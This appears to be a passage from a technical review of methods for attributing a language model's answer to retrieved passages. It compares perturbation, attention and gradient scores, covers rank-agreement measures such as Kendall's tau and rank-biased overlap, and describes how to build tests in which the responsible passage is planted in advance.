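1. Draw random sets of passages, keeping each passage with a probability of one-half.
2. Run the model on each set and convert the original answer's probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit.
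3. Fit the equation log-odds = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight wᵢ is the passage's score.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few passages. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k × log(d), where d is the number of passages and k is the number that matter.

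Fitting the equation to all eight sets in the three-passage example, without the penalty, gives weights of about 2.81 for A, 2.10 for B and 0.66 for C, the same ranking as the Shapley values. But the fitted equation predicts that removing A would cut the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.73, when the true fall is from 0.95 to 0.86. The equation adds up separate effects, so it can't account for B making A dispensable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected problems when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit to check how well the equation predicts them.

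Like AT2, ContextCite measures what a passage adds when about half of the others are missing. Kernel SHAP fits a similar equation but gives a set of s passages out of d the weight

(d − 1) / [(d choose s) × s × (d − s)]

where (d choose s) is the number of sets of that size. For 98 sentences, all the sets with one sentence together carry about 25 times as much weight as all the sets with 49. Kernel SHAP therefore emphasises nearly empty and nearly full contexts instead.

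### Comparing whole distributions

ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Attributing Response to Context*, removes one sentence at a time, as leave-one-out does. It then looks at the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the answer's. If P is the distribution with every sentence, Q is the distribution without sentence i, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

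JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The sentence's score is the sum of this divergence over all the answer's tokens, with the original wording held fixed. That takes n + 1 runs. The divergence is at most one bit per token, so it stays finite even when a removal pushes a token's probability to zero, which can make plain KL divergence infinite.

Like a gradient norm, the score doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. It can also be higher for a change that leaves the answer's probability the same than for one that alters it. Suppose the answer's token has a probability of 0.90 and two other tokens have 0.05 each. Moving 0.05 from one minor token to the other gives a divergence of 0.031 bits, while moving 0.05 from the answer's token to a minor one gives only 0.007 bits. Li and colleagues reject a simpler measure, total variation distance, because it treats these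 two kinds of change alike, but in this example their own measure ranks them in the wrong order.

They also suggest reporting that no passage was used if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. This rule can fail when passages are redundant. In the three-passage example, if the answer is one token and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the scores are about 0.018 for A, 0.007 for C and 0.003 for B. Under the rule, we would report that the model used no passage, even though the answer's probability is only 0.05 without any passages.

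### Cutting the number of runs

The table compares the costs for 200 passages.

| Method | Number of runs | For 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Single-passage gain | n + 1 | 201 |
| Leave-one-out or ARC-JSD | n + 1 | 201 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 10⁶⁰ |
| Shapley values from 5 random orders | about 5n | about 1,000 |
| Kernel SHAP with 10 runs per passage | 10n | 2,000 |
| ContextCite | chosen in advance | 32 to 256 in its tests |

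Runs also differ in length. A leave-one-out run contains nearly the whole context, a ContextCite run contains about half, and a single-passage run is very short.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. One of them stores and reuses what the model computed for the passages before the removed one, which saves about half the computation without reducing accuracy. This works because the model processes text from left to right, so removing the tenth passage doesn't change the results for the first nine.

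The other ways to reduce computation are approximations. A small model from the same family can score the large model's answer in its place, or it can discard unpromising passages and leave the large model to score the rest. A researcher can also remove whole paragraphs first and then test only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping the best two paragraphs takes 32 runs instead of 101, and most of those runs use a fifth of the text. Combinations of these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some tests.

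However, discarding passages changes the scores of those that remain. If a researcher keeps the two passages with the highest leave-one-out scores in the three-passage example, B is discarded. A's score then rises from 0.09 to 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77, because B can no longer make up for A's absence. The new score may be a better guide to what A contributes, but it no longer approximates A's original leave-one-out score.

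*TracLLM* speeds up methods such as Shapley values with a group search. To find the K most important passages, it splits the context into more than K groups, scores each group as one passage, and keeps the best K. It then halves those groups and repeats until each contains a single passage. With 200 passages and K set to 5, this takes about six rounds and scores at most 58 groups. With five random orders per round, that is roughly 290 runs, compared with 1,000 for scoring every passage individually. For a short context, the search may not reduce the number of runs.

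The paper proves that this search finds every responsible passage if the model needs all of them to give the answer, or if any one of them is enough. The proof assumes that the search uses exact Shapley values and that K is large enough. Many real cases fit neither description. In the earlier example of the mill's founder, the model needs the mill passage together with either the cabin or the Darwin passage, so the proof doesn't apply.

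Liaw and colleagues estimate all leave-one-out values without removing the passages one by one. They assign each passage a variable that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), and increasing it gradually reduces the attention the passage's tokens receive. The output then depends smoothly on these variables, so a Taylor series around the original prompt approximates how it changes. The series starts with a linear term, given by the gradient, and adds terms for curvature.

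A gradient score can misjudge a complete removal because it uses only the linear term. Liaw and colleagues also estimate the nonlinear terms. They turn all the dials together in random directions, measure how the gradient changes along each direction, and average the results in a way that isolates each passage's own terms. For the few passages with the largest expected errors, they measure the effect of actually removing each one.

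Estimating every value to within an error proportional to ε takes a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of the number of passages. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. The paper also proves that no method using the same kind of measurements can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the higher terms of the series to shrink quickly, a property the paper calls stability. In a test with twelve passages and a small Llama model, the first four terms did shrink, but only after the passage containing the answer was set aside and its effect measured directly. The paper acknowledges that removing all twelve passages one by one may be faster at that size.

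The method needs access to the model's internals, and each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run. It also shares leave-one-out's weakness with repeated information, so even an exact estimate of B's score would be only 0.03.

### Why "removal" is not one standard

Perturbation methods therefore disagree with each other even when they are calculated correctly. Leave-one-out ranks C above B, while single-passage scores and Shapley values rank B above C. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. The paper mixes these choices to produce more than 60 new methods. A researcher who reports that attention disagrees with removal needs to specify which removal method they used.

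Deleting text is the simplest option, but it can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Deletion can also leave ungrammatical text, as *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes, and it moves all later tokens to earlier positions.

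*COFT* (2026) keeps the positions aligned by replacing each removed token with a placeholder. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating unnatural input. This is doubtful for most language models, because they never learned to treat a mask as missing text. Liaw and colleagues stop the attention heads from attending to the removed tokens and keep the other tokens in their original positions. A passage can therefore be removed in at least three ways, and each could give a different score.

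Researchers can also replace the passage with another one. Covert and colleagues argue that the only replacement consistent with the rules of probability is a random draw from what could plausibly appear alongside the remaining inputs. If the Darwin passage remains, that draw might well be another passage that gives Lincoln's birthday, which could restore the fact that the researcher meant to remove. A random passage about sourdough would avoid this but make the context less natural.

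Passage size matters because it determines which repetitions are removed together. If A and B are in one document and the researcher removes all of it, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.15, a score of 0.80. When they are removed separately, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.03. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite may also need more runs when the units are as small as individual words, probably because an answer depends on more of them and they depend more strongly on one another.

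Switching from probability to log-probability can't change how leave-one-out or single-passage scores rank the passages, because the logarithm preserves order. It can change the ranking from methods that average over many contexts. In the three-passage example, C receives 7% of the total Shapley credit when v is a probability and 14% when v is a log-probability. The logarithm gives more weight to C's rise from 0.05 to 0.15 because that triples the probability. Log-probabilities are more practical for long answers. An answer of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.90 each has a total probability of only about 0.005, so even large effects produce tiny differences in probability.

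The choice between scoring the original answer and generating a new one can matter more. If the model always writes the most probable answer, it will write any answer with a probability above 0.5. Removing any one of the three passages then never changes what it writes, so all three leave-one-out scores are zero. Shapley values based on whether the model repeats its answer would give A and B 0.5 each and C zero.

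Holding the original answer fixed detects smaller effects but, like attention and gradient scores, can miss influence that passes through the answer's earlier words. Generating a new answer lets changes in earlier words affect later ones, but the researcher must then compare two texts. For models that don't reveal probabilities, *TracLLM* uses BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences the texts share. The BLEU score may barely drop if 1809 becomes 1843 and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

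Removal can also create contexts unlike the model's usual inputs. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) raises this concern about deleting tokens. Removing a whole document is less of a problem, since retrieval systems often supply different numbers of documents. But if every document is removed, a model told to answer only from the supplied text may refuse, and the original answer's low probability would then partly reflect that instruction. Leave-one-out stays closest to the prompt that produced the answer, but it handles repetition badly. Shapley values and ContextCite handle repetition better because they test contexts with many passages missing, but the model may behave differently in those contexts than it did when it wrote the answer.

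## Measuring how far two rankings disagree

Two methods can disagree about the whole order of the passages or only about which passage comes first. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and two rankings can be close on one measure but far apart on another.

### Tau, overlap and rank-biased overlap

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of passages is concordant if both rankings put the two in the same order, and discordant if they don't. With n passages there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

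tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones. Spearman's correlation, which some studies report instead, uses the same scale but compares rank positions.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked passages that the two rankings have in common. It ignores the order within the top k. With k = 1, it shows whether both methods put the same passage first.

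Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted average of top-k overlap at every depth, with the most weight on the top of the list. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the general definition. For a complete ranking of n passages, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use a version equivalent to

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵏ⁻¹ × A(k) + pⁿ, summed over k from 1 to n

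where A(k) is the top-k overlap. The researcher chooses p, between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first passage.

Suppose a removal score ranks five passages 1-2-3-4-5, an attention score ranks them 2-1-3-5-4, and a gradient score ranks them 1-5-4-3-2. The attention ranking reverses two of the ten pairs, so its tau with the removal ranking is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The gradient ranking reverses all six pairs among passages 2 to 5, so its tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Yet only the gradient ranking has the same first passage as the removal ranking.

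| Agreement with 1-2-3-4-5 | 2-1-3-5-4 | 1-5-4-3-2 | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RBO with p = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| RBO with p = 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Top-1 overlap, averaged over many questions, suits a researcher who cares only about the first passage. Tau is a poor choice here because it counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom. RBO suits a researcher who cares most about the first passage but also about the next few. The researcher needs to report p, because the attention ranking scores higher than the gradient ranking once p exceeds about 0.91. RBO also tends to be high for short lists that contain the same passages. With p = 0.8, two rankings of the same five passages in exactly opposite order score 0.53.

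Two rankings can share most of their top items but disagree about which comes first. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared two methods on a credit-risk model: SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input. The methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the tau for those eight was only 0.43. That tau left out LIME's first feature because SHAP ranked it eleventh. Researchers comparing passage rankings can avoid this problem by computing tau over all the passages.

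### Ties, tiny scores and chance

Suppose two methods score five passages. Both give the same three irrelevant passages a score of zero, but they disagree about which of the other two comes first. Such ties can easily occur with ContextCite, which sets many scores to exactly zero. If the software breaks ties by position in the prompt, the irrelevant passages end up in the same order in both rankings, and tau is 0.8. A version called tau-a gives the three tied pairs no credit, which lowers it to (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. Tau-b also adjusts the denominator for ties, giving 5/7, or about 0.71.

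Corsi and Urbano explain that Kendall's tau-a suits comparisons with a reference ranking, while tau-b suits comparisons where neither ranking is the standard. Tau-b is therefore the better choice for comparing attention with removal. They also found that breaking ties by document ID inflated the rank-biased overlap (RBO) between search-engine rankings.

Scores near zero cause a similar problem. If removing the tide passage lowers the answer's probability by 0.0003 and removing the bread passage lowers it by 0.0001, their order means very little. A researcher can treat passages as tied when the gap between their scores is smaller than the method's usual variation between runs. If one method's scores have no sign, as with gradient norms, ranking passages by the absolute value of their scores under both methods avoids a needless disagreement about passages that make the answer less likely.

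Two rankings of a short list often agree by chance. Two random orders of five passages have a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. With three passages, half of all random pairs have a tau of at least 0.33, the tau between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings in the earlier three-passage example. Averages are more informative because the mean tau between random rankings, over 100 independent questions with five passages each, would usually fall within about 0.08 of zero.

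But two rankings can easily agree more than random orders would. Suppose two methods both place the cabin and Darwin passages above the other three, but order the passages within each group at random. Their tau would average 0.6, and they would agree on the first passage half the time. A high average could therefore mean only that both methods separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Partly for this reason, Hwang and colleagues use a more demanding baseline. They generate noisy copies of one shared ranking and measure how much the copies differ.

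### How much a method disagrees with itself

If a method ranks the passages differently each time it runs, it can't consistently agree with another method. For a fixed model, prompt and answer, plain attention and gradient scores should barely change between runs. Sampled Shapley values, ContextCite and AttnTrace can change because they depend on random draws.

Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same input, changing only the random sample of data that stood in for missing features. For one rejected loan applicant, two runs gave entirely different sets of three most important features. Such changes occurred even when the model was confident in its prediction. One way of summarising the data produced steadier scores, but these could differ sharply from the scores based on the full data, so consistent scores are not necessarily accurate.

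That study used tables of personal and financial data, so its figures don't apply to passages. *Shapley in Context* (2026) is closer because it repeated calls to a language model on financial text. It found that ranks were stable when the average scores were far apart and shifted slightly when they were close. Randomness in the model's output also matters because, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP*, the usual guarantees of Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Measuring the probability of a fixed answer instead of sampling new answers avoids most of this problem.

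Attention rankings can also change when the model changes slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a mean Spearman correlation of 0.64 between the token rankings of ten copies of DistilBERT, a small model, with random noise added to the attention weights. This is a reason for caution when using one model's attention to explain another model's answer.

Three changes to the input are also worth testing:

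- **Passage size.** *Tokengeist* (2026) traced the sources of replies in 20 conversations. Splitting the text into sentences worked better than splitting it into words for averaged attention, while the reverse was true for AttnTrace. On one of the two datasets, words raised the share of true sources that AttnTrace found by 0.28. *Tokengeist* used a small sample, but its results suggest that passage size can change which method looks better.
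- **Paraphrase.** *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested three sentiment classifiers. In that study, paraphrasing the inputs lowered the explanations' stability score in all twelve comparisons, for instance from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT on one test set. There appears to be no equivalent test for retrieved passages.
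- **Passage order.** If moving a passage from first to last changes its score, the researcher should average over several orders or report the change.

A different ranking after one of these changes isn't necessarily an error, because the model may use a reworded or relocated passage differently. But the variation provides a baseline for judging differences between methods. If pairs of runs of a sampled Shapley method have an average tau of 0.65, a tau of 0.60 between that method and attention is weak evidence that the two methods disagree.

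### Shapley values and their cheaper substitutes

The most direct figures for retrieved documents come from *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with ten documents per question, five of them relevant. With only ten documents, the researchers could compute exact Shapley values from all 1,024 possible sets. They then tested how closely methods that need less computation reproduced the Shapley ranking, using the log-probability of the original answer throughout.

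Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact Shapley values and ContextCite was a close second, ahead of leave-one-out and two other Shapley estimators. Most methods agreed with the exact values on the top document more than 80% of the time. The methods differed more on lower-ranked documents.

In a second test, Nematov and colleagues searched for the k documents whose joint removal hurt the answer most, and counted how many of them each method ranked in its top k. The table gives the results for Llama 8B on one dataset, with 100 runs for Kernel SHAP and ContextCite.

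| Method | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last row, which the paper doesn't give, follows from there being ten documents. It shows that leave-one-out did much better than chance at finding the top pair but only slightly better at finding the top five.

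Nematov and colleagues also invented 20 question sets for each of three situations. When two documents were redundant, the one placed first scored higher, and swapping them reversed the scores. The paper calls this position bias, but it may come from the model rather than the attribution methods. In the published example, the model copied the wording of whichever document came first, so that document did have more influence on that exact answer and should score higher.

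When each document supplied a different part of the answer, every method identified both. But according to the paper, the scores can look the same as they do for duplicates, with one document scoring high and the other slightly lower. Comparing the answer's probability given one document to its probability given both should usually separate the two cases, since adding a duplicate changes the probability little.

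The third situation required the model to combine two documents. One said Lyra Vael was a planet's most popular actor, and the other gave her salary. All the methods gave more credit to the salary document, whichever document came first, and the paper concludes that they undervalue the document about her popularity. I am not convinced, because exact Shapley values must be equal if neither document helps without the other. The unequal scores suggest that the salary document was useful alone, which is plausible because it named a highly paid actor and the question asked about an actor's salary.

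### Agreement among attention, gradients and removal

All the methods in that comparison work by removal. As of December 2026, no published study appears to report pairwise rank correlations among attention, gradient and perturbation scores for the same retrieved passages.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, come closest to measuring this disagreement. They applied all three families to prompts with one or two supplied passages, but measured each family's accuracy rather than its correlation with the others. They found that in long contexts, masking tokens and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, while attention favoured the earlier one. Attention and removal might therefore disagree simply because of the order of the passages, and swapping the passages would help to test this.

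Researchers have measured agreement among all three families for single tokens. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT on five classification tasks and scored 500 test examples from each. The table gives the mean tau for each pair of methods among attention rollout, integrated gradients and LIME, which they ran by masking tokens.

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and masking | Gradients and masking |
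|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Sentence entailment (MNLI) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Sentence entailment (SNLI) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Agreement between gradients and masking was higher on an older type of network, reaching 0.65 on film reviews, but attention still agreed only weakly with both. Passage rankings could agree better than these token rankings, because combining many tokens may average out some noise.

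Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, studied a different task, tracing a model's output to its training data. They compared twelve methods and found that some pairs with low rank correlation still agreed well on which of two documents was more relevant. They conclude that a low correlation alone shouldn't rule out using one method in place of another. But this agreement was mainly between methods of the same kind. Across kinds, only pairings of word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

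Tau is based on how many pairs two methods put in the same order, so a tau of zero means that they agree on half the pairs. The high accuracy that Schoenegger and Roth found despite an average tau near zero is probably due to how they tested agreement. For each output, they fitted a simple model that predicts one method's choices from the other's scores. This model can learn to reverse the order, so two exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable. The results suggest that the rankings match for some outputs and are roughly reversed for others. A researcher looking for the most important passage couldn't safely substitute one such method for the other.

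### Why agreement does not show accuracy

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, because its token rankings correlated weakly with those from gradients and leave-one-out. Other researchers disputed this conclusion. Neely and colleagues objected to the test itself, which assumes that a good method should agree with established ones.

Their main evidence is that the established methods don't agree with each other on transformers, so attention's failure to match them proves little. They also show that tau can be low even when explanations look alike. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most methods highlighted similar words, but the average tau was 0.01. There may also be no single correct ranking, since several rankings could each capture part of what the model does.

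I think the conclusion is right, and it also applies to high agreement, because two methods can share an error. For example, masking and integrated gradients might both be wrong when they favour the later passage. Neely and colleagues suggest instead asking people whether explanations match their intuition, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Disagreement can still be informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their mean tau on DistilBERT was between 0.04 and 0.18, so at least one of them is probably a poor estimate. This reasoning doesn't apply to leave-one-out and exact Shapley values, which measure different things. Neely and colleagues propose testing which methods are accurate by building data whose correct ranking is known in advance.

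## Building a test in which the responsible passage is known

Researchers can test attribution methods on prompts where they know which passage is responsible because they put it there. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted made-up tokens into texts such as film reviews, let the tokens determine the correct label, and trained a model on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. Two checks showed that the model relied on the tokens. It scored at least 99.7% on every set of new texts containing them, while a model trained only on ordinary texts scored 50%, no better than chance.

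Tests with retrieved passages need no training, because the researcher can put the fact straight into the prompt.

### The procedure

1. Choose a fact the model can't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, used the password to a made-up place, and *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) used a random six-digit number. It helps if the answer has many possible values. A model will almost never guess a six-digit number, but it will guess a yes-or-no answer half the time.
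2. Plant the fact. Replace an ordinary passage with one that states it, so that the prompt stays about the same length, and repeat the test with the planted passage in different positions. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses the start, the end, and points one-third and two-thirds of the way through.
3. Confirm the cause. Run the model with the planted passage and without it. Keep the question only if the model gives the planted answer in the first run and not in the second.
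4. Run every attribution method on the same output. Save the prompt, the answer and the division into passages, and give all the methods the same copy.
5. Score the rankings against the planted passage. Score some trivial rankings too, such as a random order, the order in the prompt, and the number of words each passage shares with the question. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a benchmark is of little use if trivial methods can recover its correct answers.

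The third step has to be done separately for each question, because averages can hide bad cases. In one test, *TracLLM* planted three misleading passages for each question. On HotpotQA questions, the model gave the planted wrong answer 68% of the time with those passages and 17% of the time without them. Up to a quarter of the apparent successes could therefore have had a cause other than the planted passages.

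Checking whether the model gave the planted answer also takes care. *TracLLM* counts the answer as given if it appears anywhere in the output. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a similar rule in *Cited but Unused* and found that it had matched "1982" inside "1982-83".

In the fourth step, methods that rely on random samples should get similar amounts of computation. *TracLLM* increased ContextCite's runs from the default 64 to 500 so that ContextCite used about as much computation as the paper's own method.

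### Five designs

The five designs below differ in whether the planted passage is necessary, sufficient or both. To see what each can reveal, assume that the answer's probability is 1 when the supplied passages can produce it and 0 when they can't. The correct perturbation scores for each planted passage are then:

| Planted passage | Leave-one-out | Single-passage gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
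| One invented fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A false fact that contradicts memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two conflicting passages: the one the model follows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two conflicting passages: the other one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of three copies of one claim | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Each of two passages that work only together | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first three designs, all the perturbation scores should agree, so a method that ranks a different passage first is probably wrong. In the last two, leave-one-out and single-passage scores should disagree even if both are computed perfectly.

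Hiding one invented fact in irrelevant text tests whether a method can separate the responsible passage from noise. Zhang and colleagues hid a sentence containing the password in unrelated text, and varied the length of that text from 500 to 4,000 tokens to see whether the scores got worse. The test is easy if only one passage mentions the made-up place, because counting shared words is enough to find it. Adding a passage that is on topic but gives a different fact, like the one about Lincoln's son, makes the test harder.

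One test uses a passage containing a false fact that contradicts the model's memory. Suppose the only passage about Lincoln's birth gives the year as 1823. If the model answers 1823, it used the passage, and if it answers 1809, it probably relied on memory. An accurate method should give the passage a higher score when the model answers 1823. Sun and colleagues first asked each model the question without any passages, then kept only the false passages that contradicted its answer.

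*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how to make such passages in bulk. The researchers' software finds the answer in a passage and replaces it throughout with another of the same type, such as one city with another. The replacement must be 0.3 to 3 times as long as the original and must not already appear in the passage. The results don't always make sense. One edited passage places Amritsar in Illinois, and another still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives, although the planted answer is Sri Lanka. Researchers should therefore search every edited passage for the old answer. The method also works only for names, dates and other short answers, which is the main reason Ju and colleagues could convert only 57% of their questions.

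When two passages give conflicting answers, the method has to distinguish the passage the model used from one that is just as relevant. If one passage says Corwin was born in 1809 and another says 1823, the model's answer shows which passage it followed. A gradient norm may rank both highly because it has no sign.

Position can distort this test. When Zhang and colleagues planted three conflicting passwords, the models consistently favoured the first, so a method that always ranked the earliest planted passage first would look perfect. Swapping the passages doesn't help if the model still follows whichever comes first. The researcher also needs cases in which the model followed the second passage, which Sun and colleagues score separately.

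Planting **several copies of one false claim** tests how a method handles redundancy, since each copy is sufficient and none is necessary. *TracLLM* and Wang et al. usually planted five passages per question in a large document collection, each written to lead the model to the same wrong answer, and gave the model the fifty best matches.

**Two passages that work only together.** The earlier question about when the mill's founder was born fits this design, as long as the model needs both passages to answer it correctly. The researcher can confirm this with four runs: with neither passage, with each one alone, and with both. One passage alone might be enough, because a model may simply repeat the only birth year it sees.

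*TracLLM*'s version of this test shows why the check matters. It plants two passages. The first attributes a true answer and a false answer to different sources, and the second indicates which source to follow. A model could choose the false answer after reading only the first passage.

Any of these designs should change one thing at a time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* makes this point about tests that trace outputs to training data, because if several properties of a dataset change at once, nobody can tell why a method failed.

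### Precision, recall and their ceilings

Precision at K is the share of the K highest-ranked passages that the researcher planted. Recall at K is the share of the planted passages that appear in the top K. With P planted passages,

highest possible precision = min(P, K) / K

highest possible recall = min(P, K) / P

For K = 5, this gives:

| Planted passages | Highest precision | Highest recall |
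|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A precision of 0.60 can therefore be a perfect result. *TracLLM* reported this precision with a recall of 1.0 in several tests with three planted passages.

The recall ceiling affects published tests too. In their tests on long documents, *TracLLM* and Wang and colleagues inserted a misleading text five times, cut each document into 100-word passages, and labelled every passage that contained any part of a copy. A copy that crossed a boundary produced two labelled passages. In one of these tests, *TracLLM* had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.77. About 4.7 of the five passages it reported were labelled, out of a total of about 4.7/0.77, or 6.1. Five passages could give a recall of at most 5/6.1, or about 0.82, so its recall was over 90% of the maximum.

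Such labels can also be wrong when a copy is split across passages, because a passage that contains only the end of the copy may have no effect on its own. Dividing the document into passages first and then inserting each copy inside a single passage prevents this.

Bastings and colleagues avoid the ceilings by setting K to the number of planted items, which makes precision and recall equal, with a maximum of 1. The researcher should still report the chance level, because it varies with the share of passages that are planted. A random ranking has a precision of 0.10 on average when five of fifty passages are planted, and 0.40 when two of five are planted.

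Neither measure reflects the order within the top K. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how far down the ranking one must go to find every planted item. If three planted passages rank first, second and ninth, the result is 9, and the best possible result is 3.

Methods such as MIRAGE output a set of passages instead of a ranking, so a researcher can score them with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of responsible passages that the method flags and the share of other passages that it leaves unflagged. Zhou and colleagues point out that flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging at random all score 0.50, however many passages are responsible.

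### Measures that use more of the scores

Zhang and colleagues scale each method's scores to add up to one, then measure the share that falls on relevant text, which they define as the planted sentence, the question and the system prompt (the general instructions at the start). They include the question and the system prompt because these also affect the answer, but a method that put its whole score on the question would then get a perfect result. To compare passages, a researcher should divide the planted passage's score by the total for all passages. Methods that can give negative scores also need a rule for handling them, because they could otherwise cancel out positive ones.

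The share also depends on prompt length. If every token had the same score, 100 relevant tokens would receive 10% of the total in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 2.5% in a prompt of 4,000, so some decline in longer prompts comes from length alone. The share can also be low when the ranking is correct. If the planted passage scores 0.20 and twenty others score 0.04 each, it ranks first by a wide margin with only 20% of the total.

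The rank margin suits tests with two conflicting passages. Sun and colleagues compute it from the average rank of each passage's tokens, counting only the highest-scoring tokens in the prompt. A lower rank number means a higher score. The made-up ranks below come from a method that favours the first passage:

| | Average rank of first passage | Average rank of second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the first passage | 3 | 11 |
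| Model followed the second passage | 5 | 9 |

Within a prompt, the margin is the unused passage's rank minus the used passage's rank. It is 11 − 3 = 8 when the model followed the first passage and 5 − 9 = −4 when it followed the second, so the method picks the wrong passage in the second case. Sun and colleagues also compare the same passage across prompts. The first passage's rank improves from 5 to 3 when the model uses it, and the second's improves from 11 to 9, a margin of 2 for each. The ranks therefore depend on which passage the model used, but the method's bias toward the first passage has a larger effect. Explaining a single answer requires a positive margin within the prompt.

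Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the correct item, which for Sun and colleagues is the answer token in the passage. If "1809" has the highest score of any token, the result is 1. Second place gives 0.5 and tenth gives 0.1. Averaging over questions gives a lot of weight to first places, so ranks of 1 and 10 average 0.55, while two second places average 0.50. The measure works only for methods that score tokens. Even a perfect result doesn't guarantee that the right passage ranks first, because the passage's other tokens also count towards its score.

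### How planted labels can go wrong

Sometimes the model still gives the planted answer after the researcher removes the planted passage, because the surrounding text contains the same fact. To control for this, the researcher can find every copy and remove them all together. Yuan and colleagues tested automatic ways to do this. Masking the copies that a search found and verified closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every known copy. Masking everything that matched a key string reduced correct answers at least as much, but it covered three times the area, so it may also have hidden other useful information. When the researcher includes copies by design, removing the whole set also tests whether the model needs at least one of them.

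The question can also supply the answer, as in "Was Corwin born in 1809?", and Abbas and colleagues exclude such questions. Other passages may contain hints that are harder to spot. A useful control is to change only the planted value in the planted passage. If the passage now gives 1823 and the model answers 1823, the answer depends on the year in that passage and not just on the presence of a passage about Corwin.

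Planted text may also stand out. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) notes that in the standard test of this kind, the planted text is clearly irrelevant to its surroundings. A method that gave high scores to unusual text would therefore do well. To guard against this, Bastings and colleagues put some of their special tokens into ordinary examples, where the tokens didn't determine the label. The equivalent for passages is a decoy, such as a passage in the same style that gives the birth year of a different invented person. If the decoy scores nearly as high as the planted passage, the method may be responding to the style.

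Another option is to rewrite the text so that the planted passage fits in. Trinh and colleagues combined passages from two sources and had GPT-4o smooth them into one document without adding or removing facts. This can blur the boundaries between passages, so the researcher needs to check the labels afterwards.

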